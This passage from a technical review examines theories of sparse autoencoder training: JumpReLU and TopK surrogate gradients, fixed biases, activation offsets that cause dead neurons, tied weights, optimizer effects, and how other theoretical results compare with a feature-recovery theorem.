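For the weights, the surrogate derivative is one when the neuron is active and zero otherwise, so it leaves out the jump and changes what training optimises. In the small-scale limit, the true objective for JumpReLU is the sum of z² over active data points, but the surrogate update follows the gradient of the sum of z² − b² over those points. Subtracting b² removes the reward for barely crossing the threshold. This makes features easier to detect in the example with 384 features, where a feature direction scores about 13 times as much as a random one on the surrogate objective, compared with about 4.6 times as much on the true one.

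The weight of a data point in this surrogate update still jumps by 2|b| at the threshold, twice as much as with ReLU. The argument for extending the proof to ReLU might therefore also work for JumpReLU with this surrogate, but not with the true gradient.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, JumpReLU clearly improved only GBA. Chen and colleagues say this is because ReLU's output shrinks as the bias falls. The sharpened softplus's output would shrink just as much, since for a projection of 5.77 and a bias of −2.33 it returns 3.44, the same as ReLU. The improvement therefore comes from a difference in output size that smoothing does not remove.

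JumpReLU made almost no difference to L1 training. This suggests that a jump in the output does little harm by itself, unless the learned biases are so close to zero that JumpReLU and ReLU nearly coincide. No experiment in the paper compares ReLU directly with a smooth substitute, but the synthetic experiments use ordinary ReLU and still show the predicted relation between activation frequency and recovery, so ReLU's corner at zero does not seem to prevent learning.

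### Near-threshold selection in TopK

With TopK, a neuron's activation jumps when it enters or leaves the K largest. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measures how often this happens in trained SAEs, using pairs of SAEs attached to successive layers of small language models. Li sets the output of one active neuron in the first SAE to zero, passes the change through the model and checks which neurons the second SAE selects.

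In Li's experiments on five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the set of selected neurons changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the neurons that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, on average. Reducing the first neuron's output by 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. In one pair of ReLU SAEs, some neuron crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these neurons accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Crossing zero thus has little effect on a ReLU SAE's output. The experiments do not test the jump in a ReLU SAE's training update at zero.

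These percentages do not measure how often selections change during training, because setting a neuron's output to zero changes the input a lot, whereas a training step usually changes the weights only slightly. But Li also tests an approximation that TopK training relies on, in which the ordinary gradient treats the current selection as fixed. The standard way of predicting an intervention's effect from derivatives makes the same approximation. For one pair of SAEs on the language model Pythia-70M, the median error of this prediction was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying TopK again to the predicted pre-activations reduced the error to 12%.

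A smooth activation function with a fixed cutoff would not capture this effect. When Li let neurons enter or leave the active set but kept the old cutoff, the median error across three intervention strengths was 52%, compared with 3% when the cutoff could move. The cutoff depends on every neuron's pre-activation, so a smooth theory of TopK would have to smooth the competition between neurons as well as each neuron's own response.

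## What do fixed biases, centred data, shared weights and simplified updates leave out?

The recovery theorem also fixes several parts of the network that are usually learned during training. Chen and colleagues hold every bias at one value, set the pre-bias to zero, and use the same weights for detection and output. They also train with a few very large steps. These choices do little harm in the Gaussian model. On real activations, however, a large constant offset in the data can prevent most neurons from ever activating when the pre-bias is zero.

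### Fixed biases

Chen and colleagues say that fixing the bias loses no generality. As long as pre-activations follow N(b, 1), the bias alone determines the activation frequency, so a rule that adjusted b to reach the target frequency p would leave b unchanged.

This argument weakens once a neuron has learned its feature. In the example with 384 features, the neuron then activates on about 1.8% of data points, up from 1%. An adaptive rule with a 1% target would lower the bias from −2.33 to about −2.85, and the neuron would still detect nearly every occurrence of the feature. With a target of 0.5%, which is below the feature's own frequency of 0.78%, the rule would lower the bias to about −5.5, and the neuron would miss about a third of the data points that contain its feature, a problem that a fixed bias avoids.

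Group Bias Adaptation also controls the frequency more loosely than the theorem does. It lowers a neuron's bias when the neuron's frequency exceeds its target, but raises the bias only when the frequency falls below a separate lower limit. Between the two, the bias doesn't change, so the target acts as an upper limit.

Most SAEs instead learn their biases by gradient descent, which would not work in the small-scale limit. The derivative of the decoupled objective J with respect to b is

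Σ (w·x) φ'(w·x + b).

For ReLU and centred Gaussian projections, this sum is positive on average at every value of b, so training would keep raising the bias until the neuron was active on all the data. J would then be the sum of squared projections, and the neuron would turn towards the direction of greatest variance, which may not be a feature. This calculation is not from Chen and colleagues, but it shows that the sparsity in the theorem depends on the fixed bias.

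### Why the theorem can ignore the mean

Chen and colleagues set the pre-bias to zero on the grounds that the data is centred. Strictly speaking, non-negative coefficients give the data a non-zero mean. In the simplified model, each feature occurs with probability s/n and coefficient 1/√s, so the mean is

μ = (√s/n) Σ v_i.

The n random vectors, each of length about √d, add up to a vector of length about √(nd). The squared length of μ is therefore about sd/n, compared with d for a typical input. Their ratio is s/n, or 0.8% for n = 384 and s = 3, which is small enough to ignore.

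The mean is small because the features point in random directions and none is very common. A constant offset would amount to a feature present in every data point, which the low co-occurrence condition excludes. Many weak overlaps between features could also produce an offset. For example, suppose every feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one shared direction and is otherwise random. If n is large and each data point has 3 equally strong features, the mean is about 0.17 times as long as the typical deviation from it. With 300 features per data point, it is 1.7 times as long.

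### How a large mean keeps neurons inactive

Real activations can have much larger offsets. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models. In some layers, a few coordinates have large values that barely change from one input to the next. They measure the effect by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the sharpened softplus.)

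A neuron's projection splits into a constant shift, w·μ, and a signal, w·(x − μ), which varies with the input. When all biases start at zero, a neuron whose shift is too negative never activates. Simon and colleagues derive the share of such neurons in three steps:

1. For a random unit vector w, the shift is approximately normal with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The signal is approximately normal with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d.
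2. Among 100,000 inputs, the largest signal is about C = 4.26 standard deviations. A neuron is dead if its shift is more negative than this signal can overcome.
3. The share of dead neurons is therefore Φ(−C/γ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The dimension d cancels.

The formula gives 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. The limit is 50%, because half of all random weight vectors point away from the mean. The mean in the theorem's data model would cause almost no deaths, since γ is only about 0.09 in the example.

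TopK makes the problem worse because a neuron must also rank among the top K. Simon and colleagues approximate the share of neurons that never do by Φ(t − C/γ), where t is the cutoff that a fraction K/M of standard normal numbers exceed. With K = 64 and M = 8,192, t is 2.42, and the formula gives 98% for γ = 15. For the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, about 98% of the autoencoder's neurons were dead before training.

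Across all 454 layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of neurons that ReLU kept inactive and 0.89 with the share that TopK kept inactive. γ therefore orders the layers well, but rank correlations don't show whether the formula gives the right percentage for each layer.

The formula overestimates ReLU deaths when projections have heavy tails. In layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal along a typical random direction was 8.0 standard deviations, rather than the expected 4.3. Such extreme inputs occasionally activate neurons that the formula counts as dead. In ESM3 and a related model, layers with γ between about 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer dead neurons than predicted, while layers with nearly Gaussian tails matched the formula to within 1%. The recovery theorem also relies on Gaussian projections along random directions. These measurements are therefore direct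 evidence that its approximation can fail on real activations, although they come from protein models.

An offset can disrupt the theorem's training rule well before it kills neurons at zero bias, because neurons with the same bias no longer activate equally often. Suppose γ = 1, the mean squared projection is still one, and every neuron has b = −2.33. A neuron whose shift is one standard deviation above zero is then active on about 1.1% of the data, while one whose shift is one standard deviation below zero is active on about 0.001%.

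Separate adaptive biases could correct some of this variation. However, Group Bias Adaptation never raises a bias above zero, so if the offset keeps a neuron inactive at zero bias, only a change in the pre-bias could revive it. In Chen and colleagues' SAE for Gemma2-2B, 97% of neurons were active at some point, so this was evidently not a serious problem there. Simon and colleagues also trained SAEs without dead neurons on the representative layer of every language model they tested.

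### Learning the mean and subtracting it

A trainable pre-bias can in principle learn the mean and remove the offset, but this may take a very long time. In synthetic experiments with γ = 20, neurons that were dead only because TopK selected others revived within about 200,000 steps, as the selected neurons' activations shrank. Neurons whose pre-activations were negative on every input recovered much more slowly, and never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. For γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of neurons were still dead after two million steps.

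The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient for the weights grows with the size of the input, while the gradient for the bias does not, so neurons that are already active learn to reproduce the mean before the bias does. Second, this shrinks the reconstruction error that would otherwise train the bias. With all weights frozen, the bias learned about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps, but when the weights trained too, it reached only about 87% after a million. A theory with a vanishing output scale would miss the second effect even if it included a trainable pre-bias, because the neurons affect the bias through the reconstruction.

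Subtracting the mean in advance avoids the wait. On AlphaFold3, centring reduced the share of neurons dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. It also improved what the surviving neurons learned. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the average best cosine similarity between true features and neurons was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 neurons captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 neurons captured 73.

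A few tokens with extremely large activations can pull the arithmetic mean away from the rest of the data, so Simon and colleagues recommend centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. The table shows the share of neurons that are dead before training in four layers, which they chose because the two centres gave very different results there.

| Model and layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
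|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision), 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision), 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language), 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language), 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The two centres nearly coincided on 15 of the 19 models. But data with an arithmetic mean of exactly zero can have a typical input far from zero, so centring the data in the theorem's sense does not guarantee a good start.

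Centring also leaves the spread of the data unchanged. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, so TopK selects neurons aligned with those directions on almost every input. After centring, 73% of neurons were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead neurons. Variance in the Gaussian model is much more even, differing between directions by a factor of about ten at most when n = 384 and d = 100.

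Neurons can also die during training. With a strong L1 penalty, about 80% of neurons in one centred SAE died even though all were alive at the start.

### Shared encoder and decoder weights

Separate encoder and decoder weights let a neuron correct for overlap between features, which the theorem's tied weights do not. Suppose two features are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.87), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. A neuron that detects v₁ with tied weights responds to v₂ at half strength. With separate weights, the neuron can use the encoder vector (1, −0.58), so that it does not respond to v₂ but still responds fully to v₁, while the decoder outputs v₁ exactly.

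In this example, the decoder matches v₁ perfectly, but the encoder's cosine similarity to v₁ is only 0.87. A recovery theorem for separate encoder and decoder weights would have to specify which of the two must match the feature. Requiring both to match would rule out the encoder's difference from v₁, which is a useful correction.

Separate weights also allow a neuron to detect one thing and output something unrelated. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measure this with an alignment score, the dot product of a neuron's encoder and decoder vectors. In standard SAEs, the scores form two clusters, with many neurons well aligned and a substantial fraction near zero. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that the neurons near zero are uninterpretable artefacts. The score correlated at 0.65 with how well another SAE rediscovered the neuron's direction, but at only 0.32 with an automated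 measure of interpretability, so it only weakly predicts whether a neuron has a clear meaning.

In the small-scale limit, training on Gaussian data would pull a neuron's separate encoder and decoder vectors together. If the encoder w and decoder u are perpendicular unit vectors and the neuron is active with frequency p, the average ReLU gradient is p·u for w and p·w for u. Tying the weights may therefore change little for active neurons in the theorem's setting. A neuron that never activates gets neither gradient, so its vectors can stay misaligned, which might explain part of the cluster near zero.

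Brzozowski and Chung propose a looser constraint than tied weights. They adjust each encoder vector by a multiple of its decoder vector so that the dot product of the two is always one. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this improved reconstruction at matched sparsity and made SAEs from different random starts more similar. In standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 neurons, it reduced the share of dead neurons from roughly 20% to nearly zero.

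These results suggest that training can suffer when the encoder and decoder weights are fully independent, so the theorem may leave out a real source of failure by assuming shared weights. But aligned training's constraint still lets the encoder move perpendicular to the decoder, so it does not rule out absorption. In the earlier example of the dog neuron that does not fire on poodles, the encoder d − q and the decoder d have a dot product of one, as aligned training requires.

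### A few large steps or many small ones

The theorem's training rule computes each gradient on the entire dataset of N points, roughly pN of which activate the neuron. The learning rate must be at least about 1/(pN), so each step moves the weight vector by at least about its own length before rescaling.

The number of steps is 1/ς, where ς comes from the condition p ≤ d^(1−ς)/n and measures how far p lies below the theorem's upper limit. For n = 384, d = 100 and p = 0.01, ς is about 0.7 if we ignore constants, so two steps are enough. If ς stays fixed, the number of steps stays the same as the problem grows.

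In their language-model experiments, Chen and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 8,192 tokens. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a coordinate typically moves by no more than about the learning rate per step. A unit weight vector in 1,536 dimensions therefore needs at least about 250 steps to move by its own length, even if every step points the same way.

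Small batches also make the gradient much noisier. A neuron with a target frequency of 0.01%, the lowest that Chen and colleagues use, is active on fewer than one token per batch on average, compared with about 10,000 across all 100 million tokens. The proof relies on averages over many active data points, but such a neuron is active on that many only over the course of many updates, during which its weights change.

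Adam also changes the direction of the update. If we rotate the data and the starting weights together, the theorem's training path rotates with them, but Adam's generally does not, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. This could matter when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, as in the layers with outliers. Simon and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe another risk, which comes from Adam's running averages of past gradients. When a neuron becomes active again after a long pause, outdated averages can produce an unusually large update that makes it inactive again. The theorem's rule doesn't use past gradients, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

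Ordinary training also lets the length of the weights change, which can destabilise the biases. Chen and colleagues observed that when the pre-bias drifts far from zero, some neurons develop weights that oppose it. These neurons activate too often, so the training rule lowers their biases, and their weights then grow to maintain their output. Chen and colleagues interrupt this cycle by keeping every bias at or above −1. The cycle cannot occur in the theorem, because the pre-bias and biases are fixed and the weights have unit length.

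An SAE can reach a low reconstruction loss before its learned directions have settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoders of TopK SAEs from different random starts kept growing more similar for more than 1,000 epochs. The average cosine similarity between each neuron and its closest match in the other run levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

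This is consistent with the theorem's constant number of steps, because the two results measure different things. The theorem gives the number of full-data updates needed until each true feature has a matching neuron, whereas Liu counts passes through the data until separate runs resemble each other. Separate runs can learn the same wrong directions, or can both learn all the true features and still differ in their surplus neurons. Passes are also hard to compare across datasets. A task that takes two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so 1,000 passes through them would cover fewer examples than one pass through Chen and colleagues' 100 million tokens.

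Liu's result makes short training a plausible reason for low agreement between SAEs. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of very different widths all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after training long enough. But agreement can be temporarily misleading. When Liu reset dead neurons during training, agreement rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets. Longer training may not recover the true features either, since doubling its length barely helped in the one setting where Plascencia tried it.

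## How do other theories simplify the problem, and do their conclusions agree?

Other theories of autoencoder training replace some of the recovery theorem's assumptions with others. Some keep the interaction between neurons but start training close to the right answer. Some allow a random start but use data without sparse features, and others leave out training and study only where the loss is lowest. Most of the theories about sparse features rely on the features being rare and overlapping little, and in several theories a low reconstruction loss does not guarantee recovery. The theories differ greatly in how sparse the data must be, partly because they define recovery differently.

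### Starting near the true features

The earliest of these results assume that training begins close to the answer. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, considered a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights in which every neuron already points almost exactly along its own feature. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A neuron's projection is roughly the coefficient of its own feature plus interference from the other features in the data point. If features barely overlap, the interference is small.
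2. A negative bias, set to twice the bound on the average interference, keeps the neuron inactive when its feature is absent but not when it is present.
3. In the gradient, we can therefore replace "the neuron is active" with "the feature is present". The expected gradient becomes a multiple of w minus a nearly equal multiple of v, plus a small remainder, so it almost vanishes when w is close to v.

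A feature occurs with frequency s/n, which is also the natural scale of the gradient for a neuron that is active that often. The gradient is negligible compared with s/n throughout a small region around the true features, so the result does not establish that training moves towards them.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved that with unlimited data, gradient descent reduces the distance to the true features by a constant factor per step until the distance is small. Their proof keeps the full reconstruction in the gradient, which is manageable because only the neurons whose features are present contribute to it. The proof assumes small overlaps between features rather than random feature directions. For general sparse codes, it also limits how strongly the features as a whole align with any one direction. Their theorem thus avoids two of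 the recovery theorem's main idealisations.

In return, the theorem assumes that each neuron starts very close to its feature, within a small multiple of 1/log d. Even if that multiple is one, the distance for d = 100 is 0.22, or a cosine similarity of 0.98. The best-aligned of a thousand random neurons has a similarity of 0.32. Plascencia's threshold for recovery was 0.95, so the starting neurons would already pass it. The theorem therefore describes how training refines features that the autoencoder has already found.

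The range of workable biases is also narrow. If every coefficient is one and each neuron is at distance δ from its feature, the bias must lie between −(1 − δ) + δ√s and −δ√s. For δ = 0.1 and s = 4, the range is −0.7 to −0.2. For δ = 0.22, the range almost disappears at s = 3, and no bias works at s = 4. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction on s may be a limitation of the analysis.

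Vafaii and colleagues make a comparable simplification in their 2026 analysis of rare features. They hold the inferred activations fixed while the decoder learns, which turns learning into a linear regression. With plain gradient descent, if the most common feature is n times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest part of the decoder error takes at least n times as long to shrink as the fastest. For 16,384 features that follow Zipf's law, n is 16,384. For Adam, with known activations and a frozen normalisation, the corresponding lower bound is 128. Their own update removes this difference in speed if the activations have the same second moments under the model's prior as under inference. In real training, the activations change along with the decoder, so these figures apply only near a solution.

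### Averaging over the neurons or freezing them

The recovery theorem takes the output scale a to zero, so the network's total output also goes to zero. In mean-field theory, a instead shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of neurons, so the total output does not vanish even though each neuron's contribution becomes negligible. A neuron's gradient then depends on the other neurons only through the overall distribution of their weights.

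Nguyen (2021), in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens*, solved this limit for Gaussian inputs. (This is a different Nguyen from the lead author of the 2019 paper.) A short calculation shows why the solution is simple for ReLU neurons without biases. Random starting weights are as likely to point along −w as along w, and a pair of such neurons outputs

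φ(w·x)w − φ(−w·x)w = (w·x)w,

which is linear in x. A large network made of such pairs is a linear map, although each of its neurons is non-linear. Nguyen proves that training preserves the necessary symmetry.

A linear map can use only the variances and correlations of the data, so it learns principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. The share m of a component that the network reproduces grows at a rate proportional to the component's variance times m(1 − m), so a direction with twice the variance takes half as long to learn. With a penalty on squared weights, the network does not learn directions whose variance is too small. Without the penalty, it learns almost the identity map, which reconstructs everything but does not isolate any features.

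Nguyen shows that the width needed for the mean-field approximation to be accurate grows only polynomially with d, whereas earlier arguments would have made it exponential, and conjectures that a width well above d is enough. An SAE with 66,000 neurons in 1,536 dimensions could meet that condition, though the condition does not concern whether neurons find features.

Neural-tangent analysis also keeps the interaction between neurons. It approximates the network as a linear function of its weights near their starting values, which makes the equations solvable while all neurons still share one residual. Nguyen places a separate 2019 study by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde in this "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly change. Such an analysis can explain how the loss falls but not how features are recovered from a random start, because a neuron that begins with a similarity of 0.32 has to turn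 by more than 50 degrees to reach 0.95.

Dropping the interaction between neurons therefore removes competition, though each neuron can still change direction freely. Linearising the dynamics keeps the competition but lets neurons change direction only slightly. The mean-field approach allows both in principle, but Nguyen's explicit solution relies on Gaussian inputs, which contain no sparse features for different neurons to learn.

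### What Gaussian inputs predict

Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, study networks with a few neurons and a very large input dimension. They rule out a neural-tangent analysis because learning features requires the weights to move far from their initial values. Instead, they use the fact that projections of Gaussian inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the expected loss depends on only a small set of overlaps between weight vectors. Their equations describe how these overlaps change during training and account for the interaction between neurons. They derive the equations heuristically and conjecture that they are exact.

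As in Nguyen's theory, the network learns principal components in order of variance. When the variances are well separated, the error falls in steps, with a plateau before each new component. Individual neurons usually learn mixtures of the components. Refinetti and Goldt made each neuron learn a single component by including only the outputs of neurons 1 to k in the error for neuron k. Matryoshka SAEs break the symmetry between neurons in a similar way.

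The ReLU networks came close to the best possible error only with separate encoder and decoder weights and trainable biases. During training the biases became large and positive, which made the neurons active on most inputs and therefore nearly linear. The biases also drifted upward in the previous section's calculation for decoupled neurons. The drift therefore depends on Gaussian inputs and the absence of any constraint that enforces sparsity, not on whether neurons interact.

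Refinetti and Goldt also tested their equations on 10,000 greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Using only the covariance of the images, they accurately predicted the learning curves of networks with two, four and six sigmoidal neurons. The approximation also worked for ReLU networks and for networks with half as many neurons as input dimensions.

This is good evidence that Gaussian inputs can replace real data in theories of ordinary autoencoders. It is less encouraging for feature recovery. The covariance does not determine the features, so a network whose training depends only on the covariance cannot find them. The result may not apply to SAEs, whose neurons respond mainly to the large projections where sparse features stand out.

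### Structure that the covariance hides

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) analyses data with one direction that the covariance reveals and another that it hides. Each data point contains λ times the visible direction and ν times the hidden one, plus Gaussian noise. The model rescales the data so that the hidden direction has no extra variance. The numbers λ and ν are uncorrelated but dependent. For example, λ could be standard normal, with ν = λ² − 1.

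A linear autoencoder finds only the visible direction, but an autoencoder with one non-linear neuron can find both, depending on its activation function. If the dependence first appears between λ² and ν, as in the example, ReLU can find the hidden direction but tanh cannot. If it first appears between λ³ and ν, tanh finds the hidden direction and ReLU does not. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, can find it in both cases.

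ReLU fails in this model because it has no bias. With tied weights of length one, the loss depends on the projection z only through φ(z)² − 2zφ(z). For ReLU, this is −z² when z is positive and zero otherwise, or −z²/2 − z|z|/2. The first term measures only variance, and the second measures only asymmetry between positive and negative projections. Neither responds to the fourth-order pattern that a dependence between λ³ and ν creates. With a fixed negative bias, as in the recovery theorem, the expression becomes −(z² − b²) above the threshold and zero below it, which does respond to this pattern.

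The linear autoencoder also has the lower test loss, even though it misses the hidden direction. The model has only one neuron and two directions, so it includes neither superposition nor competition.

### Where the loss is lowest

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the network with the lowest loss recovers the features, without analyzing training. They conclude that it generally does only if the features are extremely sparse. They study autoencoders with tied weights and no biases, and they define recovery strictly: each neuron's activation must equal the true coefficient.

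Extreme sparsity means that almost every non-empty data point contains a single feature. If the weights are the true feature directions and the active feature has coefficient h, that feature's neuron outputs h. For every other neuron, the projection is h times the overlap between its feature and the active one. Cui and colleagues assume that all overlaps are zero or negative, so ReLU keeps these other neurons at zero and the reconstruction is perfect.

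When several features occur together, overlaps between their directions distort the coefficients that the neurons output. In one of their examples, three features spaced evenly around a circle have coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the neurons output 0.3, 0 and 0. The weights still match the true directions exactly, so Chen and colleagues would count this as full recovery. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

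Full recovery requires strict conditions. In d dimensions, at most 2d vectors can have pairwise overlaps that are all zero or negative, so the theorem covers at most twice as many features as dimensions. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test exceeds this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. The restriction on overlaps comes from omitting the biases, since a negative bias could keep a neuron inactive despite a small positive overlap. Recovery also requires very sparse data. If features occur independently and at most 5% of non-empty data points may contain more than one, the average data point can contain about 0.1 features, far below the roughly 300 active neurons per token in the SAE for Gemma2-2B.

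Cui and colleagues also state that the true directions minimise the loss without extreme sparsity if the overlapping features form regular shapes, such as the triangle in the example. This claim seems to fail when the network has more neurons than features. In the example, the true directions reconstruct the data point (0.17, 0.3) as (0, 0.3), but the four neurons along the coordinate axes from the first section reconstruct it exactly.

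Tang and colleagues also assume extreme sparsity and omit biases, but they allow separate encoder and decoder weights. With one feature per data point, the loss is approximately a weighted sum of errors, one for each feature. If we also fix which neurons each feature activates, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, in either set of weights when the other is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this structure piecewise biconvex.

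This simplification allows Tang and colleagues to construct many bad solutions. They consider assignments of features to neurons that an encoder can produce, in which each feature activates one neuron and some neuron responds to several features. They prove that every such assignment has a partial minimum with positive loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder within the same activation pattern cannot reduce the loss. Changing both together might, so a partial minimum need not be a local minimum.

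In their example with two perpendicular features, one neuron averages both features and the other neuron is dead. We can turn the active neuron all the way to either feature, changing encoder and decoder together, while the loss stays at one. The other feature would still have no neuron, so separating the mixture would not help by itself. Training is stuck because one neuron is dead. This fits Tang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which resetting dead neurons after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss.

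### Which conclusions recur

The table lists the main idealisations of each theory and what they allow it to conclude.

| Theory | Main idealisations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No interaction, Gaussian features, enormous width | From a random start, some neuron aligns with each feature |
| Rangamani and colleagues | Start near the features | The gradient nearly vanishes around the true features |
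| Nguyen and colleagues | Start near the features, unlimited data | Training converges close to the true features |
| Vafaii and colleagues | Fixed activations, matched moments | Rescaled updates learn rare and common features equally fast |
| Nguyen | Gaussian inputs, very many neurons | The network learns principal components in order of variance |
| Neural-tangent analysis | Weights stay near their start | The loss can fall without much change in the neurons' directions |
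| Refinetti and Goldt | Gaussian inputs, few neurons | The error falls as the network adds principal components |
| Conde Mendes and colleagues | One neuron, two directions | A non-linear neuron can find structure that the covariance hides |
| Cui and colleagues | No dynamics, no biases | Full recovery of coefficients requires extreme sparsity |
| Tang and colleagues | No dynamics, no biases, extreme sparsity | Wrong solutions exist, some with zero loss |

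Most theories with hidden features assume both sparsity and small overlaps to keep a neuron inactive when its feature is absent. The total interference depends on both, so data with more features per point needs smaller overlaps. Rangamani and colleagues need overlaps well below 1/s², and Nguyen and colleagues need them below about δ/s. For s = 3 and δ = 0.22, these limits are 0.11 and 0.07. The largest overlap in Chen and colleagues' simulations is about 0.4, yet training can recover all the features, so the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

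The theories also assume very different amounts of sparsity. The number of features per data point can grow as a small power of n in Rangamani and colleagues' result, must stay constant in the recovery theorem, and is effectively one in the extreme-sparsity results. Most of these proofs don't show what happens when the data isn't sparse. Sparser data does not always make recovery easier, since Kögler and colleagues' sign-based autoencoder found the features only when most coordinates were non-zero.

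The conclusion that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery has broader support. Tang and colleagues reach it for sparse features, and Conde Mendes and colleagues reach it for a hidden direction in mostly Gaussian data. Nguyen's unregularised network also reconstructs Gaussian inputs without learning any particular features. These results share few assumptions, so the conclusion is unlikely to depend on any one of them.

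Other conclusions depend on a particular idealisation. Learning in order of variance comes from networks that are effectively linear. The recovery theorem requires about n p^(−s) neurons because of decoupling, and the other theories have no equivalent requirement. Vafaii and colleagues provide some evidence that interaction matters more as features overlap more. Their method lets overlapping features suppress one another while it infers the activations, and removing this suppression reduced recovery as the overlaps grew. However, that interaction occurs during inference, whereas the recovery theorem removes an interaction from the training updates.

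### How recovery and spurious optima can both be true

Tang and colleagues prove that bad solutions exist, but not that training from a random initialization is likely to reach one. The recovery theorem does cover random initialization, but it assumes an extremely wide network and omits the reconstruction term that makes many of those solutions stationary.

Width also reduces the chance of a bad start, in which two features activate the same neuron. Suppose each feature initially activates only the neuron best aligned with it. If the features are nearly perpendicular, their best-aligned neurons are close to independent random choices among all M neurons. With 384 features and 1,024 neurons, about 72 pairs of features would share a neuron at the start. With the 3.8 × 10⁸ neurons that the recovery theorem requires, the chance that any pair would share one is about 0.02%. These estimates describe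 only the starting point, and neurons in a narrow network may still separate during training.

The two results are also compatible because the definition of recovery places no condition on surplus neurons, so a network can recover every feature while many of these neurons respond to mixtures.

Tang and colleagues' benchmark suggests that SAEs can learn most features despite spurious optima. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each present in 1% of the data, and SAEs with 16,000 neurons. TopK recovered 84.9% of the features and Matryoshka 83.7%, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. The average data point contained only about ten features, but the TopK SAE had about 54 active neurons per data point, compared with nearly 2,800 for ReLU and 1,600 for JumpReLU. Recovery may therefore have depended more on how strictly each method enforced sparsity than on unlucky initialization. Adding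 a penalty that tied some neurons to known features raised TopK's recovery only to 87.6%.
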